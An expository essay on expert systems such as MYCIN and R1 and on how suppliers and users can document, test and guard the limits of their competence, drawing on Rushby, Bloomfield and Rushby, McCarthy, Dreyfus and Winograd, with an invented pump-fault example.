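# Human oversight of expert systems and the documentation of their limits

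## What an expert system knows and where its knowledge ends

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a specialist field by applying encoded knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. The first ones came out of Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. DENDRAL proposed structures for unknown organic molecules, and MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics. Large companies adopted the technique in the 1980s, and people built systems for work as different as laying out processor logic and applying the British Nationality Act. The name went out of fashion in the 1990s, but SAP, Oracle and other suppliers built rule engines into their business software, and firms still use them to encode policies that change often.

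A good expert system can do about as well as the specialists it copies when a case is one its builders had in mind. When a case falls slightly outside that range, the system may give a wrong answer that looks exactly like its right ones. The hospital, agency or company that uses the system (the using organisation) cannot see this boundary on the screen, so somebody has to tell it where the boundary is. MYCIN is a good system for studying why this is hard, because its builders published so much about it, including its arithmetic.

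### From specialist to program

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the Stanford team's own account, names two main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine is the general machinery that applies them to a case.

MYCIN's engine works backwards from a goal, as Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System*. The top rule depends on whether the patient has an organism that needs treatment. The engine looks up the rules for deciding this and finds one under which organisms associated with significant disease need therapy. It then looks up the rules for establishing significance, one of which depends on whether the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule infers where a culture came from, so the program prompts the physician for this information.

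MYCIN gathers only the facts that its designers provided for, so it does not ask about a fact that no rule mentions. In 1975 the system had 200 rules (almost 500 by 1978) and 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or whether the patient has a fever. Shortliffe notes that these parameters would describe a patient completely only if they included everything clinically relevant, which he calls "a dubious assumption at present".

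An explanation facility lets the user see the rules a program is using. When the program asks a question, the physician can type WHY to see the rule that needs the answer. Typing WHY again shows the rule that needed that rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. HOW lists the rules behind a conclusion already reached. Neither command can display a rule that nobody wrote. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives an example in which the physician follows the chain up to a rule for deciding which organisms require therapy. The rule requires that the organism's identity be "known". Typing HOW for that condition shows that the identity, a group A streptococcus, has a certainty of only .29 on a scale that runs up to 1. MYCIN treats anything above .2 as known. A physician could easily misread the word, but could find out what it meant by typing one command.

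MYCIN's rules came from infectious-disease specialists. The domain expert is the specialist whose knowledge goes into a system, and the designer, called the knowledge engineer in older texts, is the person or firm that encodes that knowledge and builds the program. Usually a MYCIN expert stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer converted it into LISP, the project's programming language. Shortliffe brought a working prototype to the meetings so that the two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, could see the consequences of what they had said at the previous meeting. The program that other physicians would eventually use lacked anything the experts had found too obvious to mention or the programmer had lost in the conversion.

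Much of the knowledge base's growth came from correcting mistakes. Van Melle describes a way of working in which an expert sees the program get a case wrong and adds a rule to fix it. The new rule must at least apply to that case. The software engineer David Parnas criticized this way of building programs. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, quotes him as finding that rules obtained by studying people are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and that developers add a new one whenever they meet a case the old ones miss. Some of MYCIN's experts were more positive and felt that writing rules made their own decisions more consistent. But if Parnas is even roughly right about the process, the limits of a knowledge base fall wherever its builders stopped finding failures, and nobody chose them deliberately.

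### One rule, worked through

MYCIN stores a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), with each clinical fact and nearly all its rules. Zero means that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against balances out.

Under one of Shortliffe's rules, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty factor of .8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose the program assigns a certainty of 1.0 to the stain result, .8 to the rod shape and .6 to the aerobic growth. The calculation is as follows.

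1. The engine checks the conditions in order. A value of .2 or less would count as false, and the engine would abandon the rule. Here all three pass.
2. The premise as a whole takes the lowest of the three values, which is .6.
3. The engine multiplies that by the rule's own factor: .6 × .8 = .48. This is the certainty that the organism belongs to the family.
4. If another rule points the same way, the engine combines the two results by the formula X + Y(1 − X). A second rule worth .40 would raise the total to .48 + .40 × .52, or about .69.

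Most of MYCIN's certainty factors mix probability with cost and benefit, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter by the Stanford team, so .69 does not mean a 69 per cent chance. *Pseudomonas* in a burned patient, for instance, gets extra weight not only because it is likely but also because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The formula in step 4 also raises the total quickly, so that ten separate rules worth only .2 each bring it to about .89. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the functions that combine them.

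The Stanford team had spotted several of the weaknesses by 1976. They later changed how the program weighs conflicting evidence but otherwise kept the scheme, largely because the program's advice was good. That is a reasonable defence for cases like the ones they had tried, but not for unfamiliar ones, because no value between −1 and +1 indicates that the rules were written without such a patient in mind.

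### The trial against human prescribers

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a blinded trial of the quality of MYCIN's advice, and the edited version of the article, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gives the full figures. A physician unacquainted with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, making sure to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student worked from the same summaries, with access to textbooks and no time limit. The trial also included the treatment the hospital had actually given, so MYCIN was compared with nine human prescribers.

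Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then assessed all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer was among the prescribers. For each case, they wrote down their own choice of treatment and then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two marks count as "acceptable" here.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, of 10 | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
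|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The 65 per cent is a rate of approval by other specialists, who disagreed a good deal among themselves. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and marked the program down. So the figure does not measure how often MYCIN was right or wrong.

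MYCIN led the best human by only two ratings out of 80, and the ratings covered just ten patients. On majority verdicts it tied with the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors had covered every organism partly by overprescribing. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. The results suggest that on these cases MYCIN performed at the level of Stanford's specialists and well above the student, which was impressive for 1979.

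Ten cases provide little evidence about rare failures. If MYCIN left a treatable organism uncovered in one case out of five, it would still get through ten cases without a miss about one time in nine (.8 to the tenth power is .107). This calculation is rough because it treats the cases as a random sample, when the physician chose them to be varied and hard. Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases the main limitation. They say that further testing on several hundred cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no figures.

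A system's domain of competence is the set of cases and operating conditions in which someone has shown it to be reliable. On the evidence of this trial, MYCIN's domain is choosing the first antibiotics for meningitis from a careful written summary. All ten patients had meningitis, so the results don't show how well the program handles other diseases. The domain also depends on where the program is used. Shortliffe notes that its default figures for which drugs work on which bacteria came from Stanford's own microbiology laboratory, and that another hospital could substitute its own. A hospital that kept Stanford's figures but had different patterns of drug resistance could run the same program on the same kind of patient and be outside the domain without any sign of it.

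### Cholera

The best-known example of a case outside an expert system's knowledge comes from John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that if a user tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before then.

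McCarthy gives the case only as an example of MYCIN not knowing its limitations, but his separate description of what the program can represent suggests a reason for it. MYCIN has entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. Its rules therefore cannot test whether a patient will die before the drug works.

MYCIN compares each answer with a list of expected ones, tries synonyms and spelling corrections, and rejects anything that still doesn't match. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after the program was finished, and McCarthy says that MYCIN outputs "unrecognized response" when a user enters new bacteria of that sort. But the program checks only the words, so it accepts the description of the cholera patient, in which every term is on the list.

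The physician gets no warning from the certainty factors either. Shortliffe reports that the program assigns a certainty of 1 to anything the physician enters without qualification, and that it selects drugs only by the organism's identity. A physician who reports cholera without qualification therefore gives MYCIN a case that appears more certain than most of the meningitis cases in the trial, where the laboratory had not yet identified the cause.

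McCarthy calls expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Brittleness has come to mean a sharp fall in the quality of a system's answers outside the cases its designers foresaw, often with no warning to the user.

One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, and MYCIN was designed for blood infections and meningitis, not cholera in the gut. McCarthy grants that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. He thinks MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense as long as the user has some and understands the program's limitations. He asked several experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own microcomputers, and they disagreed. Some said yes, if someone kept the medical knowledge current. Others thought it nowhere near usable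 outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limits. McCarthy suspected that they disagreed partly about whether doctors could be trusted to understand documentation of those limits, and that programmers' habitual low opinion of their users contributed to the disagreement. MYCIN had not gone into production use when he wrote.

In the following sections, a "statement of limits" means documentation, given to the organisation using an expert system, of where the system is reliable, where it is unreliable and where it is untested.

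### Advising and deciding

The physician protects the cholera patient by checking the program's recommendation before treatment begins. In advisory operation, the system recommends, and a person with the authority, information and time to refuse makes the decision. In autonomous operation, the output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. The overseer is the person assigned to check the outputs and to overrule or stop the system.

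MYCIN's builders meant it to be advisory, and sometimes called it a consultation system. They had first thought of a program that would read patient data from three Stanford computers and warn about unsuitable prescriptions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* admits that a dialogue with the physician appealed to them partly because it spared them from linking the three machines. As a side effect, this probably made MYCIN safer, because the person receiving the advice had also supplied the facts and so knew something about the patient. If a hospital connected the same rules directly to its patient records and its pharmacy, the knowledge base would not need to change, and the pharmacy would dispense the tetracycline without a physician reviewing the advice.

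There are three main views on how far an organisation using an expert system can rely on the system's written limits. The first is that it can rely on them a good deal, provided that designers write them as testable requirements, including errors the system must never make. The second is that written limits will always have gaps, because problems arise from things the designers never thought to mention. The third is that the organisation should rely mainly on a qualified person who can check the system's reasoning and reject it. The disagreement is over four questions: whether written limits are complete, current and read; whether overseers notice errors outside the system's domain; when a recommendation counts as a decision; and who must state the limits and answer for the errors.

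## The view that limits should be written as testable requirements

Engineers normally judge a program against a requirements document, which sets out what the program must do in enough detail for a tester to tell when it has failed. Expert systems in the 1980s seldom had one. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, examined the problem in his 1988 report for NASA, with cockpit aids for civil aircraft in mind. He points out that without requirements a system can fail in service without anyone noticing, because its users don't know what the correct output would have been. For example, a wrong diagnosis of a patient or an engine can look reasonable until someone performs an autopsy or takes the engine apart.

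If the limits belong to the specification, the designer has to write them so that a test could prove them wrong. "Correct on at least 90 per cent of faults in clean-water pumps" meets this requirement, as does "never recommends running a pump with its outlet valve shut". "Use with caution in unusual cases" doesn't, because no result could contradict it. With testable limits, the organisation using the system can ask for the test results instead of taking the supplier's word, and can repeat the tests on its own cases.

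### Dividing up the requirements

Designers had a fair excuse for leaving requirements out, because nobody can say in advance exactly what a skilled diagnostician does, and an expert system's abilities change as its builders experiment. Rushby responds by separating the part that is hard to specify from everything else.

Service requirements cover everything except the expertise: input and output formats, processing speed, and the explanations a user can call up. Designers can specify and test these as strictly as they would for a payroll program. Competency requirements concern the knowledge itself and may have to stay rather vague. One of Rushby's examples requires a system to match the factory's experts at diagnosing faults in a machine from the read-outs of certain modules.

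Rushby divides competency requirements into desired and minimum competence. Desired competence is how well the customer expects the system to perform, usually by comparison with human experts. Minimum competence is how badly it may perform, stated as errors it must never make. He thought that precise minimum requirements, and proof that a system met them, might decide whether AI software gained wide acceptance for critical work.

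His example is AALPS, the Automated Air Load Planning System, which SRI built to plan how an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment should be loaded onto transport aircraft. Sometimes the crew unloads by parachute in flight, which means moving heavy equipment around inside the aircraft. It is hard to define the best loading plan and even harder to check that a given plan is the best. But any plan must keep the aircraft balanced, or "in trim", at every stage of the unloading, and a second program can check this without any expertise in loading. It computes the centre of gravity at each stage from weights and positions, and rejects the plan if the result ever leaves the safe range.

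AALPS is about as favourable a case as one could find, because physics determines which error to forbid. Medicine is harder. After the cholera case, one might want to require that MYCIN never return a treatment that leaves the patient to die of something else first. That is sensible, but a program that checked it would need the knowledge of illness and death that MYCIN lacked. A cruder requirement, that MYCIN never recommend treatment for an infection of the gut, is easy to check because the program records the site of infection. I suspect many minimum requirements would have to be narrowed like this, from a general duty not to cause harm to a list of excluded cases.

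Desired competence needs a standard of comparison, and Rushby wants the parties to agree on it before anyone starts building. The standard may be the objectively correct answer or the answer that experts give from the same information. The target also has to be realistic, since it makes no sense to demand 90 per cent agreement with one expert if experts agree with each other only 70 per cent of the time. There is a better option for systems that diagnose faults in man-made machines, because engineers often have an accurate mathematical model of how the machine behaves. A tester can put a fault into the model, give the resulting symptoms to the expert system, and see whether it names the fault. A computer can repeat this for as many faults as the tester likes, without the expense of paying a panel of specialists.

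### Finding the boundary

Rushby objects that trials like MYCIN's show that a system can work well but do not measure how often it works badly. To find a system's limits, testers need cases on both sides of them.

Rushby cites a recommendation by the researcher Robert O'Keefe to combine three sources of test cases: a random selection, obscure or complex cases that even experts find difficult, and cases that experts invent where records are lacking. How well the cases cover the range of inputs matters more than how many there are. Large numbers still help, and they need not be too expensive if testers look for implausible answers rather than grade the fairly good ones. Rushby also suggests running a simple weighted sum of the inputs alongside the expert system, for tasks where such a formula works reasonably well. Testers can accept or spot-check the answers on which the two agree and send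 the disagreements to a human expert.

Another technique is to take a test case and change it slightly. Rushby regards such AI software as fragile because very similar inputs may produce wildly different outputs, so a good answer on one case is weak evidence about similar cases. Testers can vary the input values, the certainty the user attaches to them, and the certainty factors in the rules. MYCIN's developers varied the certainty factors and found that the exact values made little difference. A sudden change in the output is not always a fault, because similar symptoms sometimes call for different diagnoses, but Rushby would still expect the system to require further evidence before switching. If the answer changes suddenly and the domain expert can give no reason for it, the testers have probably found an area where the system's knowledge is limited.

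Testers should also make each rule fire at least once or, by a stricter standard, both fire and fail to fire. An inference engine often has several usable rules at once, and which one it applies first can change the conclusion. Rushby proposes a test mode in which the engine follows every successful path, so that someone can decide, for any case with more than one answer, whether all of the answers are acceptable.

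A program can find some gaps by examining the rules directly, without running any cases. In an example that Rushby takes from Bellman and Walter, the rules should always set a variable to "high", "medium" or "false", depending on a condition and a number. When the condition doesn't hold, the rules give "high" above 20, "medium" above 6 and up to 20, and "false" below 6, but no rule covers exactly 6. Rushby gave the rules to a theorem prover, which could not prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover produced the proof in a couple of seconds.

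Contradictions can be harder to see. Take four rules:

- if P or Q, then A
- if Q or R, then B
- if A, then D
- if B, then not D

Whenever Q is true, the system concludes both D and not D. Yet no two of these rules contradict each other, so a checker that compares rules in pairs will find nothing wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give this as one reason for the decline of expert systems: rules that were reasonable one by one could be inconsistent or incomplete together. (Robin Bloomfield works on software safety at City St George's, University of London, and the two revised their report in June 2025.)

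Checks of this kind find missing combinations of things the designers already represented. They would not have found MYCIN's gap on cholera, which testers could discover only if someone thought of a patient with the disease.

### What happened to R1

R1 was an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out how the components of an order for a VAX computer should fit together. Rushby recounts its acceptance test as a warning. The plan was reasonable. R1 would configure 50 orders, a panel of 12 human experts would examine the results, and the developers would correct the faults. The cycle would repeat every three weeks with 50 new orders until R1 was good enough.

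In practice, each cycle used the last ten orders that had come in. After five cycles and 50 orders, the company judged R1 expert enough for routine use. Many of the orders had been trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones. John McDermott, who developed R1, admitted that at the end of the tests it was "still a very inexperienced configurer". One year later, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers were following its detailed layouts.

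A sample of 50 recent orders can easily miss rare types. A type that makes up 2 per cent of the work has about a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 random orders (0.98^50). Also, because the developers corrected R1 between cycles, only the last ten orders tested anything close to the version that went into service.

The human experts disagreed among themselves about the right way to configure a machine, so some of the changes may have been matters of taste, and the 40 to 50 per cent isn't an error rate. DEC had no agreed standard for telling a correction from a preference, which is also a failure of specification. As far as Rushby's account goes, nobody wrote down which kinds of order R1 had never handled either. If they had, the reviewer could have concentrated on those.

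*Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes how IBM and NASA's Johnson Space Center later tried to put Rushby's categories into practice. They had first surveyed expert-system projects in NASA, other government agencies and companies. Fewer than half had any documented requirements, and over 60 per cent reported trouble judging how much their tests covered. Follow-up interviews showed that many developers did not know the existing techniques for this, perhaps because they were often domain experts with little programming experience.

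The team then advised a group of Space Shuttle flight controllers who were building a program to monitor electrical faults on the orbiter. In most of this group's projects, the controller served as expert, developer and user, and the group regarded requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". Their existing tests included a set of about ten special cases, and they considered testing finished once the program passed those. The advisers got as far as draft requirements and a draft design. A parallel effort for the planned space station would have checked prototypes against minimum competency requirements, but the station's architecture changed and no prototype reached that stage.

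French and colleagues call the results "moderately successful at best". They blame the short engagement of six to eight months and the lack of any process for making projects keep to the method. Their experience is evidence that showing people how to write testable limits isn't enough to get them to do it. We can learn little from it about how good the limits would have been, since no project finished testing against them.

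A project may be unable to write requirements while its system's abilities are still unknown. In *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, Gilstrap recommends writing them later in the development method of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. That method builds a series of prototypes, and he would have developers write the requirements only after resolving the major uncertainties, usually after trying a version in the field. He would make requirements compulsory for highly critical projects, and he lists "system boundaries" among the things that may need a special test. He adds that it isn't reasonable to demand 100 per cent success, because human experts don't achieve it either. This seems right for desired competence, but not for minimum competence, which is meant to name the errors that nobody is prepared to accept.

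### A pump-fault adviser

Nobody in these accounts published a finished statement of limits, so this example is invented. A supplier sells a rule-based adviser that diagnoses faults in industrial pumps. A maintenance engineer enters readings, and the adviser gives the likely cause, such as a worn bearing or a blocked inlet. The supplier tests it on 500 past faults whose true causes engineers had found by taking the pumps apart. In 480 of these, the pump was the type the designers had in mind, moving clean water at a fixed speed. In the other 20, the pump handled slurry or had a variable-speed motor.

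| Test cases | Number | Diagnosed correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 480 | 456 | 95% |
| Outside the domain | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 500 | 462 | 92.4% |

The accuracy given in the sales brochure will probably be 92.4 per cent. This is correct for the test set, but it holds for a customer only if 4 per cent of the customer's cases also fall outside the domain. If the outside share is *p*, the accuracy is .95(1 − *p*) + .30*p*, or .95 − .65*p*. At a quarry where 20 per cent of the faults are in slurry pumps or variable-speed pumps, accuracy drops to 82 per cent. The same adviser then gives 18 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 7 or 8, and 14 of the 18 are about pumps it was not built for.

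Even the 30 per cent figure is uncertain, because it is based on 20 cases. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 per cent, which would put the quarry's overall accuracy between 78 and 87 per cent. The supplier should therefore give the counts as well as the percentages.

A one-page statement of limits might read as follows.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Advice to a qualified maintenance engineer on the likely cause of a pump fault. The engineer decides what to do. |
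| Equipment | Single-stage centrifugal pumps of 5 to 75 kW with fixed-speed electric motors, moving clean water. |
| Input ranges | Shaft speed 1,400 to 3,000 rpm; water temperature 5 to 60 °C; bearing temperature 0 to 120 °C; vibration 0 to 20 mm/s. All readings less than ten minutes old. |
| Results inside these limits | 456 of 480 test cases correct (95%). |
| Exclusions | Slurry pumps and variable-speed motors. Only 6 of 20 test cases correct (30%). |
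| Untested cases | Sea water; two faults at once; pumps that share an inlet pipe; the first day after an overhaul. Accuracy unknown. |
| Errors it must never make | Advising anyone to keep a pump running with a bearing above 95 °C. Advising anyone to run a pump with its outlet valve shut. Giving a diagnosis when a required reading is missing or out of range. |
| Version | Rule set 4.1. These results do not apply to any later rule set until the supplier has repeated the tests. |

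The exclusions and the untested cases need separate entries, because an engineer might reasonably treat them differently. The supplier knows that the adviser performs badly on slurry but does not know how it performs on sea water.

A document in a drawer will not stop anyone from entering a slurry pump, so the supplier can also turn part of it into an input check, a small program that runs before the rules do:

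1. Look up the pump in the plant's equipment register, and stop if its type, its motor or the liquid it handles is not on the permitted list.
2. Stop if any required reading is missing or more than ten minutes old.
3. Stop if any reading lies outside its stated range.
4. If nothing has stopped the process, pass the case to the adviser. Otherwise show the reason and no diagnosis, for example: "No diagnosis. This pump handles slurry, and the adviser is reliable only for clean water."

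The check reads the type of liquid from the register because an engineer in a hurry may click "clean water" without thinking. It shows no diagnosis, not even one with a warning, because even a tentative diagnosis would give the engineer an answer.

Suppose that the check catches 90 per cent of the outside cases but also turns away 5 per cent of the inside cases because of stale readings and errors in the register. Out of 100 faults at the quarry, the adviser now declines 22, 18 outside cases and 4 inside ones. It answers the other 78 and gets about 73 of them right, or 93 per cent. Wrong answers fall from 18 to about 5. But the quarry's engineers have to diagnose 22 faults without help, which may be a serious problem if the quarry bought the adviser because it was short of engineers.

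The system's output must be checked for the errors it must never make. As with AALPS, a second program can do this without any information about why pumps fail, by comparing each piece of advice with the current bearing temperature and valve position and blocking anything on the forbidden list.

Both checks depend on what somebody recorded. If a flood washes sand into the quarry's clean-water intake, the register will still read "clean water", and the case will pass.

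### Intended use and operating conditions

The top line of the statement gives the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and cases for which the supplier offers the system. The supplier chooses the intended use, whereas the domain of competence has to be established by testing. A supplier could offer the pump adviser for "all industrial pumps" and be wrong from the start about a fifth of the quarry's cases. Comparing the intended use with the domain of competence is one of the more useful things a buyer can do with a statement of limits.

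*Defining The Intended Use Of Medical Expert Systems* (Hyman, 1990) takes up the question for medicine, where the wording of an intended use can matter a great deal after something goes wrong. In a companion paper, *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems*, Hyman expects lawsuits when a patient receives poor care because somebody relied on such a system, and he regards the division of responsibility between that person and the manufacturer as a key issue. Both can cite a precise intended use in a dispute. A hospital can learn a lot about what it is taking on by using the program for other purposes if the intended use is "for use by qualified physicians in choosing the first antibiotics for suspected bacterial meningitis", but almost nothing if it is "to assist in patient care". However, a supplier may be tempted to write an intended use so narrow that hardly any real case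 satisfies it, so that it can collect fees while disclaiming responsibility for errors.

Developers of automated vehicles have gone further and made the operating conditions, which they call the operational design domain, part of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that driving is easier on a freeway or in a traffic jam than on city streets, so developers can make a stronger case for safety if they restrict the vehicle to the easier conditions. They then require it to disengage outside them. The hazards depend largely on the domain, so developers have to choose it early.

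The vehicle has to detect whether it is still inside the permitted domain, and the developers have to show that it does this accurately enough. This is similar to the pump adviser's input check but harder, because the quarry has a register of its pumps, while a car has to assess the road from its sensors.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain further into what they call micro-domains, each with its own simple backup. In traffic, the backup might be forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a highway, longer-range cameras and speed control would suit better. The idea carries over fairly easily to rule-based systems, since the errors forbidden for a pump may differ between start-up and steady running.

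### Assurance, and what its advocates concede

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one, if nothing else is known about it. So if the pump adviser made none of its forbidden errors in 500 test cases, it has roughly even odds of making none in the next 500. For catastrophic failures in an airliner, where the tolerable rate is about one in a billion flight hours, it would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone that the rate had been met.

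Engineers can remedy this with other evidence about the system. If examining the design makes them 95 per cent confident that it contains no relevant faults, then *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. They set out their reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports particular claims, and those claims support a claim about the whole system. The statement of limits then summarises this argument, which other people can examine.

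Bloomfield and Rushby consider this depth of understanding out of reach for systems that learn from examples, and they devote most of their report to ways of managing without it. Rule-based systems do better here because a person can read the rules. But the engine can apply wrong rules perfectly, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that the rules may come from informal knowledge that nobody has validated.

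When engineers cannot establish in advance that a system is always safe, they can check that it is safe in the situations it encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby call the component that does this a guard. In one of their examples, an unmanned aircraft under AI control is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, or geofence. An ordinary navigation system can tell where the aircraft is, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it starts to leave. The safety argument depends on those two systems, so it doesn't require an understanding of how the AI works. Sometimes it is worth changing the task to make a guard possible, for example by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track instead of letting it share the road.

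Guards can also monitor lesser claims, which gives early warning that the written limits no longer fit. If the quarry's faults had resembled the test set, the pump adviser's input check would have declined about 8 cases in 100. Staff who see it decline 22 in 100 know within a few weeks that their plant's workload differs from the test set, even if nobody has yet traced a wrong diagnosis.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want regulators to look at the deployed system in its application, not only at the AI model inside it. They would extend model cards, the short documents that developers publish about a trained model, with assurance cases for the complete system. The same reasoning applies to the pump adviser, whose supplier can state its accuracy on clean water but cannot know what the quarry pumps.

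The two authors are fairly frank about the weak points. Some concern the guards:

- A guard needs to know the state of the world, and where only AI can perceive it, the guard may share the errors of the system it is checking.
- Guards add complexity and can introduce failures of their own.
- Simple guards tend to be crude. An emergency brake that reacts to everything will stop the car too often.
- A design may be so original that the checking tool can't handle it. They give the example of an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which might defeat an aerodynamic simulator.

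Bloomfield and Rushby's concession about the requirements themselves is more serious for anyone who hopes to write limits in advance. They say that hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm, "is not an exact science" and that even its best methods can miss things. They describe the assumptions about a system's environment as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering effort. They also accept that many accidents in complex systems happen when every component meets its requirements but the components interact in a way nobody expected. Designers would have had no reason to write an input check for such a case.

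## The view that the limits cannot be fully written in advance

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that designers will miss some hazards, and they respond with more evidence and more guards. Others who studied expert systems in the 1980s thought that no amount of care would complete the list of hazards. To write down every condition under which a system fails, its designers would have to know every assumption behind its rules, and even the domain experts who supplied the rules don't know them all.

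On this view, experts rely on background knowledge that they cannot list, so part of it never reaches the designer. The system's rules then depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down, and people usually discover such an assumption only when it fails. The world also changes after the supplier delivers the system, so an assumption that held throughout testing may stop holding.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, chaired a panel on the limits of expert systems at the 1985 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. According to the conference record, *Expert Systems* (Winograd, Davis and colleagues, 1985), the other speakers were Stuart Dreyfus, Brian Cantwell Smith and Randall Davis. The panel's remarks were published four years later in *Expert Systems* (Davis, 1989), whose abstract calls the issues "no less relevant today".

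Winograd had met this problem in his own work on SHRDLU, a program he wrote around 1970 that followed English instructions about coloured blocks on a table. Whitley (1990), in *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, a doctoral thesis from the London School of Economics, explains that SHRDLU could resolve most ambiguities because its world contained so little. Those who tried to widen such programs found it hard to represent common sense. Winograd and Dreyfus each co-wrote a book, published in 1986, that makes the argument at length.

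### What experts cannot put into rules

*Mind over Machine*, which Stuart Dreyfus wrote with his brother Hubert, a philosopher, describes five stages in learning a skill. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without context. An advanced beginner has seen enough real cases to recognise some features directly. A competent performer, faced with too many features, sorts them by importance and takes responsibility for the choice. A proficient performer sees the whole situation from a particular perspective, so some features stand out. An expert generally knows what to do without consciously deciding.

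If this is right, rules describe a skill only up to the third stage, and an expert who is asked for rules can give only the ones a competent performer would follow. Whitley describes a project to build an expert system for diagnosing lymphoma from slides. The pathologist would state the diagnosis and then the reasons, and the observer suspected that the pathologist thought of the reasons after making the diagnosis, perhaps to please him. A designer in that position encodes the reasons, although they may have little to do with how the pathologist reached the diagnosis.

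Designers already had a rough test for whether a task suits an expert system, which Whitley calls the "telephone heuristic". If the expert could not solve the problem over the phone, because it requires seeing or touching something, the task is probably unsuitable.

The Dreyfus brothers concluded that expert systems would never perform as well as human experts. MYCIN's trial is evidence against a claim that strong, but it used written case summaries. Someone else had already examined each patient and decided what to mention, so the trial tested only the part of the job that an expert could do over the telephone.

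The argument about limits needs only the weaker claim that experts cannot list all the signs by which they would recognise an unusual case. Whitley supports this claim with an observation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. People almost always notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and only then call in someone who can specify the problem. To write a list of exclusions at design time, designers would have to specify the problems before anyone had noticed them.

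### Assumptions that appear when they fail

*Understanding Computers and Cognition*, by Winograd and Fernando Flores, draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter pays no attention to the hammer while hammering until its head comes loose. Winograd and Flores think that much of what people know is in the background in the same way. Designers have to divide a subject into definite objects and properties before they can write rules, and the program cannot represent whatever they left out.

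Even ordinary words depend on this background. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether there is water in the refrigerator. The right answer depends on whether the person wants a drink, needs to fill a car radiator, or is looking for the source of the damp that spoiled some photographic plates. People rarely notice the ambiguity because they usually know why someone is asking.

A user of an expert system often doesn't know which hypothesis a question is meant to test. Whitley recounts a study by Roth and colleagues of technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an unfamiliar electromechanical device. The program asked whether the symptoms were "observed at only one setting of the device". Its designers wanted to know whether the fault also occurred at the opposite extreme. One technician tried a single setting, found the fault there, and reported that it occurred at one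 setting, when in fact it occurred at both. The question had seemed clear to the designers because they knew the hypothesis behind it.

This failure would have been hard to list in advance. The device was the right one, the technician was the intended kind of user, and the program expected the answer he gave, so an input check would have accepted it. Roth and colleagues also found that the knowledge engineer who was watching often had to step in to explain terms or point out where to take a measurement. Without this help, more sessions might have gone wrong.

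Whitley attributes the problem to how knowledge passes from the expert to the user. The expert and the knowledge engineer can check what they mean with each other, but the user usually has only the program. The expert may never hear that a user was confused.

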